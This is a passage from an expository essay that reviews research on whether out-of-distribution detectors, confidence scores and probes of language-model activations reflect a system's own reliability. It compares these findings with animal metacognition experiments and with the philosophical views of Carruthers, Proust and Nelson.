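Outlier exposure depends on which foreign images the engineers choose. Li and colleagues tried another remedy, giving the foreign images their own label, but it depends on the same choice. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

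Larger networks with more varied training data learn more of the distinctions that matter, but the improvement is slow. For the largest network tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle still fell short by more than five percentage points on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did worse. These limits apply to detectors that use one network's features and have no description of the alternatives, such as the correct names that Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied.

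### Alarms without harm

A detector can also correctly detect a change in the data that doesn't make predictions worse. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied prior-fitted networks (PFNs) in *When to Trust a PFN*. These models learn from millions of synthetic tables how to make predictions from a table. A PFN receives labelled rows and new, unlabelled rows together, and predicts the missing labels without further training.

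The researchers counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. They looked closely at four datasets where the drop was smaller. The AUROCs in the table measure how well each score separated batches of shifted rows from batches of ordinary ones.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Energy | Largest softmax probability |
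|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Census income (Folktables) | −3.1 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The two distance scores detected the shift almost perfectly in all four datasets, as did a standard statistical test that compares whole batches. The two scores based on the network's outputs were less consistent. A bank might care about losing 4.4 points of accuracy, so an alarm could be warranted in that case. But on a fifth dataset, Adult Income, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, and 12 of 15 standard detectors still raised an alarm on practically every batch. The shifted records came from women, fewer of whom had high incomes in the data, so "low income" was more often the right answer.

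Nguyen and colleagues prove a formula that explains such cases:

drop in accuracy = E₀[(r − 1) · ℓ]

Here ℓ is 1 for a case the classifier gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right, r is how many times as common the case is after the shift as before, and E₀ is the average over the original data. Cases the classifier gets right contribute nothing, however much the shift changes how common they are. The formula applies only if every case that occurs after the shift could also have occurred before it.

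Suppose the camera mislabels all teal ties and no others, and the stock is 10% teal, 60% plain blue or green, and 30% striped. If the owner changes the stock to 10% teal, 20% plain and 70% striped, r is 1 for the teal ties and accuracy stays the same, although 40% of the mix has moved. If the new stock is instead 20% teal, 55% plain and 25% striped, r is 2 for the teal ties. Accuracy then falls by 0.1 × (2 − 1), or 10 points, although only 10% of the mix has moved. A detector that measures the size of the change ranks the first shift as worse, even though only the second lowers accuracy. To rank them correctly, it needs some indication of which ties the camera mislabels.

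### Harm without alarms

*Beyond Accuracy* tested whether confidence still identifies errors when satellite images get worse. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the features of each of 16 image encoders on clean images, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. They measured how much accuracy improved when the system abstained on the least confident 10% of images. The improvement shrank to about zero as the corruption grew. For a few encoders it became slightly negative, which means the discarded answers were right more often than the ones the system kept.

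Part of this decline is arithmetic. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, so discarding 10% of the answers could raise it to at most 93%. Under the heaviest cloud it was 15%, and discarding 10% of the answers, all of them wrong, would have raised it to only about 17%. The selective-classification gap is a fairer measure. It is how far accuracy falls short of what a perfect ordering of the answers would give, averaged over all levels of coverage. For a random ordering, the average gap is −a ln a, where a is the accuracy without abstention.

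| Cloud | Accuracy | Average gap | Average gap of a random ordering (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

Confidence therefore got worse at ranking the answers. Its gap was about a quarter of the gap for a random ordering on clean images, half at severity 3 and 70% at severity 5. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over several encoders and datasets.

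In about 10% of the test images, corruption had moved the features more than the median distance and the classifier was over 90% confident in a wrong label. The share was 14% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Because the features had moved, a detector that measured distance in feature space might have caught some of the errors that confidence missed. The researchers suggest using such a detector but tested abstention only with confidence.

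Rabanser and Papernot found the same trend in three other settings. They sheared, rotated and moved a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs at increasing severity, and tested a cancer classifier on tissue slides from a different hospital. As the shifts grew stronger, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering would give. They conclude that selective classifiers make confident errors under shift and need better ranking or a separate shift detector.

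This can happen without any unusual input, as with the crescents. Rotating them can move points from one crescent to places where the other crescent's points used to lie. The moved points then have familiar coordinates and get a confident but wrong label, much like the blue tie in case (c).

Rabanser and Papernot also give an upper limit on how much a shift can widen the gap, based on the size of the difference between the two distributions, so a sufficiently small shift, measured in the right way, can do little harm. The limit doesn't imply that a large shift must do harm, so it is consistent with the harmless shifts in the tabular data.

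### Foreign images that show known objects

Faulty test collections have made detectors look worse than they are. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers commonly use as examples of images outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Many of the images showed objects from those classes. The share was 59.5% in Places, 57.0% in Species, 25.6% in Textures and 20.2% in ImageNet-O, but only 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in a collection of plants from iNaturalist.

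Some foreign classes overlap with known ones, as "hayfield" does with ImageNet's "hay". Other pictures of foreign classes happen to include a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife. One picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, has oranges in the background. A strong network correctly recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect a foreign image. A weaker network missed the oranges and guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a success.

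When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed pictures containing known objects from the test data, the share of unfamiliar images that detectors wrongly accepted fell substantially, in some cases by more than half. They also built NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image for known objects. They made simple synthetic images as well, to test for particular weaknesses, including some that a camera failure might expose. Surprisingly many detectors failed to flag these images, especially methods that worked well on natural photographs. A detector that is good at recognising unfamiliar objects may therefore still miss a camera failure.

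Contamination may affect one of the results from Li and colleagues. They found that confidence scores were no better than chance at detecting images from the "striped" class of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that this class often shows zebras, which are also an ImageNet class. If the zebras were still in the test, some of the networks' confidence was justified. This objection is weaker for the results on ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a clean, manually curated set of 31,807 images. It doesn't apply to the dog images, because that network had no dog label.

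### Where detection may be enough

Defenders of out-of-distribution detection can reply that unfamiliarity and error coincide under semantic shift. If an object belongs to none of the known classes, every available label is wrong, so every correct alarm prevents an error. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and the perfect detector in their experiment had a precision of exactly 1 on new classes. Someone who worries only about new classes can therefore reasonably ask for a detector that flags them.

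This reply is sound but limited. The detector still misses errors on familiar ties, and it has to work well on new classes that resemble the known ones, where overlapping features cause the most trouble. The reply doesn't apply to covariate shift, because a correct label is still available. Li and colleagues add that, for this kind of shift, engineers design networks whose outputs stay the same when irrelevant conditions change, so using those outputs to signal such changes works against that aim.

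Another reply is that newer methods follow harm more closely. One of these, CALD by Nguyen and colleagues, adapts Detectron's search for disagreement to prior-fitted networks. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to keep labelling a set of familiar rows correctly while changing its predictions on the new batch. If the new batch is also familiar, these aims conflict because similar rows would need different labels, and the loss on the labelled rows stays high. If the batch is sufficiently different, the aims interfere less and the loss falls, so CALD treats an unusually low loss as a warning.

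With a model called TabICL, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches in six of seven harmful shifts, and 71% in the seventh. It raised no false alarms on Adult Income, where most standard detectors almost always raised one. The nearest-neighbour score raised an alarm on practically every batch in five of the seven harmless shifts, while CALD did so in two, diabetes readmission and bank marketing. The researchers chose a setting for each dataset using known shifted data, which an engineer would not have, although they report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

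CALD is therefore an improvement, but it still partly measures unfamiliarity. In a controlled test with two classes of points, moving the points a short way along the boundary between the classes did not reduce accuracy and raised few alarms. Moving them further did not reduce accuracy either, but it did trigger alarms. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding a second signal, the drop in the network's average confidence. They prove that this drop approximates the loss of accuracy under several assumptions, including that confidence matches the frequency of right answers in the shifted data. Nobody can check that assumption without labels, as the two possible evenings in the tie shop illustrated.

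### What the signals represent

In the weakest sense of "represent", where a state only has to correlate with a condition, many of these scores represent a change in the data very well. In the tabular experiments, distance in feature space correlated with the shift even when accuracy rose. In the satellite experiments, confidence correlated with correctness much less under cloud than on clean images. A score can therefore represent unfamiliarity without representing unreliability, and what it represents can depend on the test conditions.

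The stronger sense requires the system to use the state to guide what it does. A selective classifier does this when it abstains because its confidence is low, even under heavy cloud, where abstaining hardly improves its accuracy. To represent its reliability, the system also needs the state to keep matching that reliability when conditions change.

Research on camera-assisted aircraft landing has produced two definitions of model scope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) follows Guérin and colleagues in defining it as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines it as the inputs for which the network's internal state contains the meaningful features on which its output has been shown to rely. If those features are missing, the system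 should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident.

This second definition comes closer to the sense of "represent" that involves use, because it concerns the features that produce the answer. It could flag a scarf that gets a confident "blue" without activating the features the camera uses for ties. But the right features can be active and still have the wrong values. In case (b), the feature for the cloth's colour may be fully active and indicate green.

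## Do models have special information about their own correctness?

A signal inside a model can predict the model's errors without containing any information specific to that model. Suppose a shop assistant watches a camera label ties for a week, then predicts that it will mislabel the teal ones. If that prediction is as accurate as predictions from any signal inside the camera, those signals probably reflect how hard the ties are to label. The camera's internal signals are evidence of privileged access only if they predict errors that an equally capable outsider can't.

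The answer also affects how engineers monitor a system. If other models can predict a model's correctness as well as the model itself can, engineers can use a second model to monitor the first, even when the first model's internal workings are secret.

Most research on this question uses language models, because researchers can give the same questions to several models of similar ability. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", the model works as a classifier with two labels.

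### How a probe works

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a particularly simple probe. They give a model a question and record one layer's activations at the last token, before the model has produced any of its answer. This gives a list of numbers, h. They then let the model answer and mark the answer right or wrong. After many questions, they average the lists for the questions the model got right and, separately, for those it got wrong. If w is the first average minus the second, and μ is the midpoint between them, the score for a new question is

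score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and μ is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, so the probe predicts a right answer. The second activation has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the model's success, but not that the model uses this information. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

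Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Google's Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked it whether each was correct. Scrambling the model's representation of the answer almost eliminated its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break after the answer recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring them at some later positions recovered none of it, although a probe could predict the model's verdict from the activations there too.

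### Predicting success from the question

Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested them on other kinds of questions. They compared each probe with an outsider, a simple classifier that uses a numerical summary of the question's text to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

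| Test questions | Probe | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems with several steps) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the outside predictor did better than the probes for five of the six models. The probes usually did better on other kinds of questions, but they failed on GSM8K. They did well on simple sums, so the failure seems to concern multi-step problems, not arithmetic in general.

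The researchers conclude that the activations contain information about the model's abilities that the question's text does not. However, their outsider couldn't attempt the questions itself, and predictions from another language model's activations might have carried over to new questions just as well.

Some of the models answered "I don't know" without being invited to, and probe scores were lowest on those questions. Cencerrado and colleagues connect this with work by Javier Ferrando and colleagues on small Gemma models. Ferrando's group used sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a network's activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. They found features that distinguish entities the model knows about from those it doesn't. Changing these features affected whether the model refused to answer, so the model uses them.

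But a model can recognise a name and still give the wrong answer. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers from the model Mistral 7B was 1892 for the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. Every model also tends to recognise famous people, so a feature that marks known entities can affect when a model refuses to answer without giving it any advantage over an outsider in judging whether its answers are correct.

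### Common misconceptions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied false statements that a model may make confidently, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions and come with right and wrong answers. Their probes read a model's activations at the end of each supplied answer.

In four models, the probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while scores based on the models' outputs reached only 0.44 to 0.64. One of these scores was the probability the model gave when asked whether an answer was true. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Neither helps much if the model consistently favours a misconception.

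The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. Qwen2-7B's stated probability of truth scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets, while a simple classifier using the model's activations scored 0.91 to 0.97.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects what a model writes. Adding the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Adding random directions had almost no effect, so the probe's direction itself has some effect on the model's answers.

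However, probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly elsewhere, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA may therefore learn to recognise popular misconceptions. Probes also have the benefit of labelled examples, which the output scores don't.

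The results show that a model's activations contain information about whether a claim is true. They don't show that the model has information about its own reliability that others lack, mainly because the benchmark supplied the answers and no outsider judged them.

### Predictions by another model

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict whether each of the two would correctly answer questions from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. When given only the question, neither model predicted its own success better than the other did. Llama's predictions about its own answers were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama's answers were right 78.2% of the time.

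Those two figures are weak evidence on their own. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would do just as well. When the predictors were also given the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the correct answers.

A further experiment scored predictions by AUROC, on which a constant prediction gets 0.5. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. It then predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. For Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's record.

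Other models' records therefore help a great deal in predicting which questions a model will get wrong. But the general predictor was trained on more examples in total, so its success doesn't rule out that a model has a small amount of information about its own correctness that the predictor didn't pick up.

### A threshold in the wrong place

A probe can also appear to reveal hidden knowledge because the model is using the wrong threshold. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 90% on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data.

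Most of this information was already in the model's output scores. The margin, which is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", had an AUROC of 0.89. Suppose valid conclusions typically have a margin of 4 and invalid ones a margin of 2. The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above 0, so it accepts them all, but a threshold of 3 would separate them.

Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of about 2.9, which raised accuracy to 81% on forms of argument they had not used to fit it. That gain accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points by which the probe outperformed the model, and the threshold requires no access to the activations. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin was nearly as informative as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.980 against 0.989.

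AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the results on common misconceptions. The probe kept a larger advantage on a task in which the small model had to check where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. The probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59. With longer routes, both were close to chance.

Even the probe's remaining advantage could arise without privileged access. A model that always answers "yes" is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, so anyone who can tell whether a conclusion is valid can predict the model's errors. A probe on the activations of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, separated the same valid and invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.99.

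When models wrote their own conclusions, an outsider needed even less information to predict whether they were correct. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted a 4-billion-parameter model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the model's activations. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise.

### Questions on which models disagree

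Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons between models can hide a private signal. The models they studied were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so someone who knew exactly which questions one model would get right could predict another model's success about 80% of the time without knowing anything about it. A private signal can make a difference only on the remaining 20%.

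One study trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it compared how well probes on the model's own activations and probes on the other models' activations predicted whether that model answered correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Gemma's activations predicted the correctness of its own factual answers slightly better than the other models' activations did, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness. This suggests that Gemma's advantage comes from representing the questions better.

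They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations now did better than the outsiders' in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect 1. On mathematics they had no advantage, and on one of the two datasets the outsiders usually did better.

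The factual advantage is small, and the predictions themselves were poor. In a version of the test that included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the published figures for Gemma on TriviaQA imply an average AUROC of about 0.53 using its own activations and 0.50 using the best other model's. Using the best layer instead of the average gives about 0.56 and 0.48, respectively.

The test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. On every question in this subset, whether the outsider answered correctly is the opposite of what its probe has to predict, so any trace of its own correctness in its activations would push the probe toward the wrong prediction. Such a trace would itself be information specific to one model, so the result is still evidence that private signals exist, but the disadvantage makes it hard to judge how large they are.

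The difference between facts and mathematics plausibly arises because the facts a model can recall depend on its particular training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends largely on the problem. Ashuach and colleagues found that the factual advantage is absent in the early layers and becomes reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. Qwen3-32B showed a similar advantage on two of the three factual datasets, but none of these comparisons includes the strongest current models.

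### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. In their view, a model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The report must also involve *second-order computation*, meaning that it comes from a state that represents something about another of the model's states.

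Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could predict labels derived from a model's activations from the input alone, and do so as well as the model itself. Earlier researchers had taken the model's success at this task as evidence of introspection. The same problem affects correctness signals, because whether a model will answer correctly is a fact about the model that can often be predicted from the question. Of the results above, only those on factual questions where models disagree give direct evidence that the first condition holds, and the effect there is small.

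The second condition is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Its reports could be accurate even if nothing in the system represents the activations *as* activations. Similarly, a feature that responds to unfamiliar names and directly makes "I don't know" more likely could produce sensible refusals, even though it represents something about the name rather than about the model's memory.

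Kumaran and colleagues make the strongest case for a second-order signal. The probability Gemma gave to its answer's tokens predicted, with an AUROC of 0.67, whether it would later endorse that answer. Adding its stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.83. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, its activations after the original answer also helped predict whether the new one would be correct. The AUROC was only 0.61, but Gemma's stated confidence and other outputs predicted this no better than chance.

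They call the signal second-order because it is partly independent of the process that chose the answer and can conflict with it. This is a weaker requirement than the one Singh and colleagues set. A model that writes "Sydney" and then recognises that Sydney doesn't fit the question has made two judgements about Australia, and the second need not be about the first.

In one experiment that supports this reading, Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than wrong answers of its own, so the check doesn't depend on having produced the answer. However, the supplied errors may have been easier to spot, and the researchers did not test whether another model could judge Gemma's answers equally well.

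Another definition of introspection does not require one state to represent another. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report introspective if it is accurate and the process it describes helps to cause it. They trained a model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked it to state those preferences. The model made good choices early in training, while its reports were still poor. The reports later became accurate too, although they had not trained it to give them.

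Atkinson and colleagues also found that the parts of the network that made the choices overlapped more with the parts that produced the reports in models that reported accurately. The experiment was about preferences, but researchers could look for the same overlap between the parts that retrieve a fact and the parts that state confidence in it.

A simpler test would separate knowledge from familiarity. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether a feature tracks the state it supposedly represents or only a cue that usually accompanies that state. For correctness, researchers could ask the model for facts it lacks about famous people and facts it has about obscure people. If the signal tracks fame, it detects familiar names, but if it tracks correct answers, it is more likely to concern what the model can recall.

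### Learned facts and circumstances of use

The trivia, exam and misconception experiments test facts that models learned in training, and the logic and mathematics experiments test problems they can or can't solve. None of them tests whether a model has information about the circumstances in which someone is using it, which correspond to the lamp in the tie shop. A model could have a private signal for whether it remembers Milne's birth year and still lack that information.

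The wording of a prompt affects a language model's reliability. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing of their logic question, the allowed answer words and the order of the options. Across 90 combinations in five models, accuracy fell as the margins moved away from the threshold, while the margins' ranking of the conclusions changed much less. So the wording made answers unreliable even when the model could still distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, and the models did not correct for it.

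Singh and colleagues instead studied interference with the model's activations. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey found that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and included trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with the sea.

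Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected some of the altered activations and rarely raised a false alarm on ordinary trials. But they often reported altered activations when only the prompt had changed. Even with "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Their reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual, whether in their activations or in the prompt.

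## Does declining to answer show that a system represents its own reliability?

Llama and Qwen could at least report that something was wrong. A selective classifier can only withhold its label, without indicating why. Comparative psychologists face the same difficulty with animals that skip hard trials. Some take skipping as a sign of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Others see only a choice between a risky option and a safe one, which is how Chow's rule treats abstention.

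### Animals that may skip a trial

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues trained a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. The dolphin could also press a third paddle to skip to an easier trial. It did this mainly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to classify. People given the same options behaved almost identically.

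The dolphin may simply have learned a third response to a third kind of sound. Tones just below 2,100 hertz had often led to mistakes, so escaping from them had brought better results. On that explanation, the dolphin resembles Brandom's parrot after its owner has trained it to keep quiet under the lamp.

Robert Hampton ruled out this explanation in 2001 by making monkeys decide before they saw the test. Two rhesus macaques each looked at a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take or decline a memory test, which involved picking that picture out of four. A right answer earned a favourite food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining always earned a less attractive food. On a third of the trials, the monkeys had to take the test.

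These compulsory tests provide a baseline for measuring how much the choice to decline depends on memory. Suppose a monkey remembers 60% of the pictures and, for the rest, guesses among the four options. Its accuracy on compulsory tests is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. If it declines at random, its accuracy on the tests it chooses to take is also 70%, but if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, its accuracy on those tests is 100%. Both of Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on compulsory ones. They also declined more often when Hampton left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember.

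*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox and review of earlier work, adds that Hampton's monkeys declined more often after long delays and stayed accurate on the tests they took. It also describes an experiment in which Nate Kornell and colleagues had monkeys bet on answers they had already given. A risky icon gave a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while a safe icon always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

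Hampton (2019) reports that declining improves monkeys' accuracy more when they can already see the test. This is expected if a visible test provides extra cues, such as how strongly one picture stands out. Designs like the dolphin's, where the animal hears the tone before deciding whether to decline, therefore provide weaker evidence that it is monitoring its own state.

### Confidence in the rat brain

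In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues looked for confidence signals in rats. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right to indicate which was stronger. While the rats waited to find out whether they would get a reward, the researchers recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

They compared the neurons' activity with a simple model in which a rat senses the share of odour A with some random error, picks a side according to whether its reading is above or below 50%, and is more confident the further the reading is from 50%. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reading's average distance from 50% is as follows:

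| Share of odour A | After right choices (points) | After wrong choices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (hard) | 10.1 | 6.4 |
| 70% (easy) | 20.6 | 3.7 |

In this model, an easier mixture raises confidence after right choices but lowers it after wrong ones, because a reading of an easy mixture that falls on the wrong side of the boundary usually falls close to it. Many of the neurons fitted the model closely. Someone who knew only the mixture could not have predicted the difference between right and wrong choices, so the neurons carried information about what had happened inside the rat on that trial. In another version of the task, the reward was delayed and the rats could give up and start again. They waited longer when the model predicted higher confidence.

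*Behavior and modality general representation of confidence* found that single neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex tracked confidence whether the rat had used smell or hearing. In *Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues found that inactivating this region disrupted the link between confidence and waiting but left the rats' choices just as accurate.

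However, a rat may wait simply because it expects a reward, without representing the decision that makes the reward likely. In *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm*, rats stayed longer at a spout when the experimenters made a reward there more likely.

### Carruthers's deflationary account

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that experiments like these don't show metacognition. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) call "The left-hand line is longer" a first-order thought because it is about a line, and "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" a higher-order thought because it is about the thinker's own state. They add that one process can control or monitor another without representing it. For example, attention controls perception, but nobody counts attention as metacognition.

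On Carruthers's account, animals skip trials because of competition among beliefs and desires of different strengths. Suppose a monkey has to judge whether a screen shows many dots or few. The food it gets for a right answer is worth 1 to it, the boring pause after a mistake is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0.1. If it believes "many" with a strength of 0.9, answering has an expected value of 0.8, so it answers. If it believes "many" and "few" equally strongly, either answer has an expected value of 0, so it skips. This explanation involves only states about dots, food or pauses, and none about the monkey's own reliability.

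Whether capuchin monkeys skip hard trials seems to depend partly on how often guesses succeed. When they had two possible answers, they got little benefit from the option to skip, and some researchers concluded that capuchins lack metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that they might just mind risk less, since a guess succeeded half the time. Michael Beran and colleagues later gave capuchins six possible answers, which cut the success rate of guessing to one in six, and the capuchins began to skip hard trials. Physical effort may matter too. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, gorillas sometimes respond slightly differently from other great apes, possibly because they are more sensitive to it.

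People who do these tasks say that they skip because they are aware of being unsure. Carruthers and Williams reply that people may work this out afterwards, and that the uncertainty could have caused the choice without any awareness of it. They describe a study by Toby Nicholson and colleagues in which people did a version of the animal task and also rated their confidence in words. If both tasks drew on the same ability to monitor oneself, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was nearly zero. Autistic adults matched other adults on the animal task but did worse on the ratings, and skill at judging other people's mental states was related only to the ratings.

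This is good evidence that the two tasks differ, but it doesn't settle what the animal task measures. Correlations can also be low when tasks measure differences between individuals imprecisely. Carruthers and Williams concede that there might be two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to believe it.

They treat the search for information in the same way. A monkey that doesn't know which of two places contains food will look before it chooses. Many psychologists conclude that it knows it is ignorant. On Carruthers's view, the monkey is curious about a question about the world, namely where the food is, and this curiosity directly prompts it to look. A camera that takes another photograph whenever its confidence is below 0.8 likewise wouldn't need to represent its own ignorance.

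Hampton's monkeys are a harder case, because the test was still hidden when they decided whether to take it, and the trials differed mainly in what the monkeys remembered. Carruthers can say that a weak memory makes the test less attractive, but then the strength of the memory has to guide the choice. Hampton concludes that some of this behaviour appears to depend on introspection of private states.

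### Proust on feelings that guide control

The philosopher Joëlle Proust agrees that these animals don't need thoughts about their thoughts, but denies that metacognition requires them. On Proust's account, feelings such as a sense of difficulty or of being about to remember evaluate a mental activity as it happens. They arise from how the activity proceeds, such as how quickly and steadily an answer emerges, and experience tunes them to predict success. For example, someone with a name on the tip of the tongue keeps trying because the name seems close, and doesn't need the concept of memory to have that feeling or act on it.

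This view fits Hampton's monkeys well, because the cue that guides them concerns their own remembering. Carruthers and Williams would answer that a feeling can help control an activity without being about it. The two sides therefore agree on much of the mechanism but disagree on whether evaluating a process in order to control it is enough to represent it. The rat experiments don't settle the disagreement, because either a feeling about the choice or an expectation of reward would make the rats wait longer.

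### Crows, parrots and chimpanzees

In *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson makes the stronger claim that some animals satisfy Sellars's own requirements. The argument starts from Sellars's later work, which allows that animals without language represent their surroundings with inner maps. A map represents things through its own physical features, as a bigger circle on a road map can stand for a bigger city. Nelson argues that a map can't represent sameness or difference this way, because things are the same or different only in some respect, such as colour or shape. An animal that uses these relations must therefore classify its own representations, and Sellars thought this second level distinguishes conceptual systems from mere maps.

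In 2021, Anna Smirnova and colleagues trained crows and amazon parrots to choose the card that matched a sample in colour, shape or number of items. The birds were right on 79% of trials with new cards, and on 82% when the cards matched only in size, which they had not been trained on. Nelson accepts that an inner map could explain this, since the bird only has to look for a feature of the sample. In the next test, neither card shared a feature with the sample. If the sample showed a cross and a square, the right match was a triangle and a circle, and the wrong one was two triangles. The birds had no training on such relations, but they chose correctly 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

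One could try to draw sameness on a map by placing matching items close together. Nelson replies that distance on the map could then no longer represent distance in the world. This is plausible, but Nelson calls it a conjecture, and the argument depends on it.

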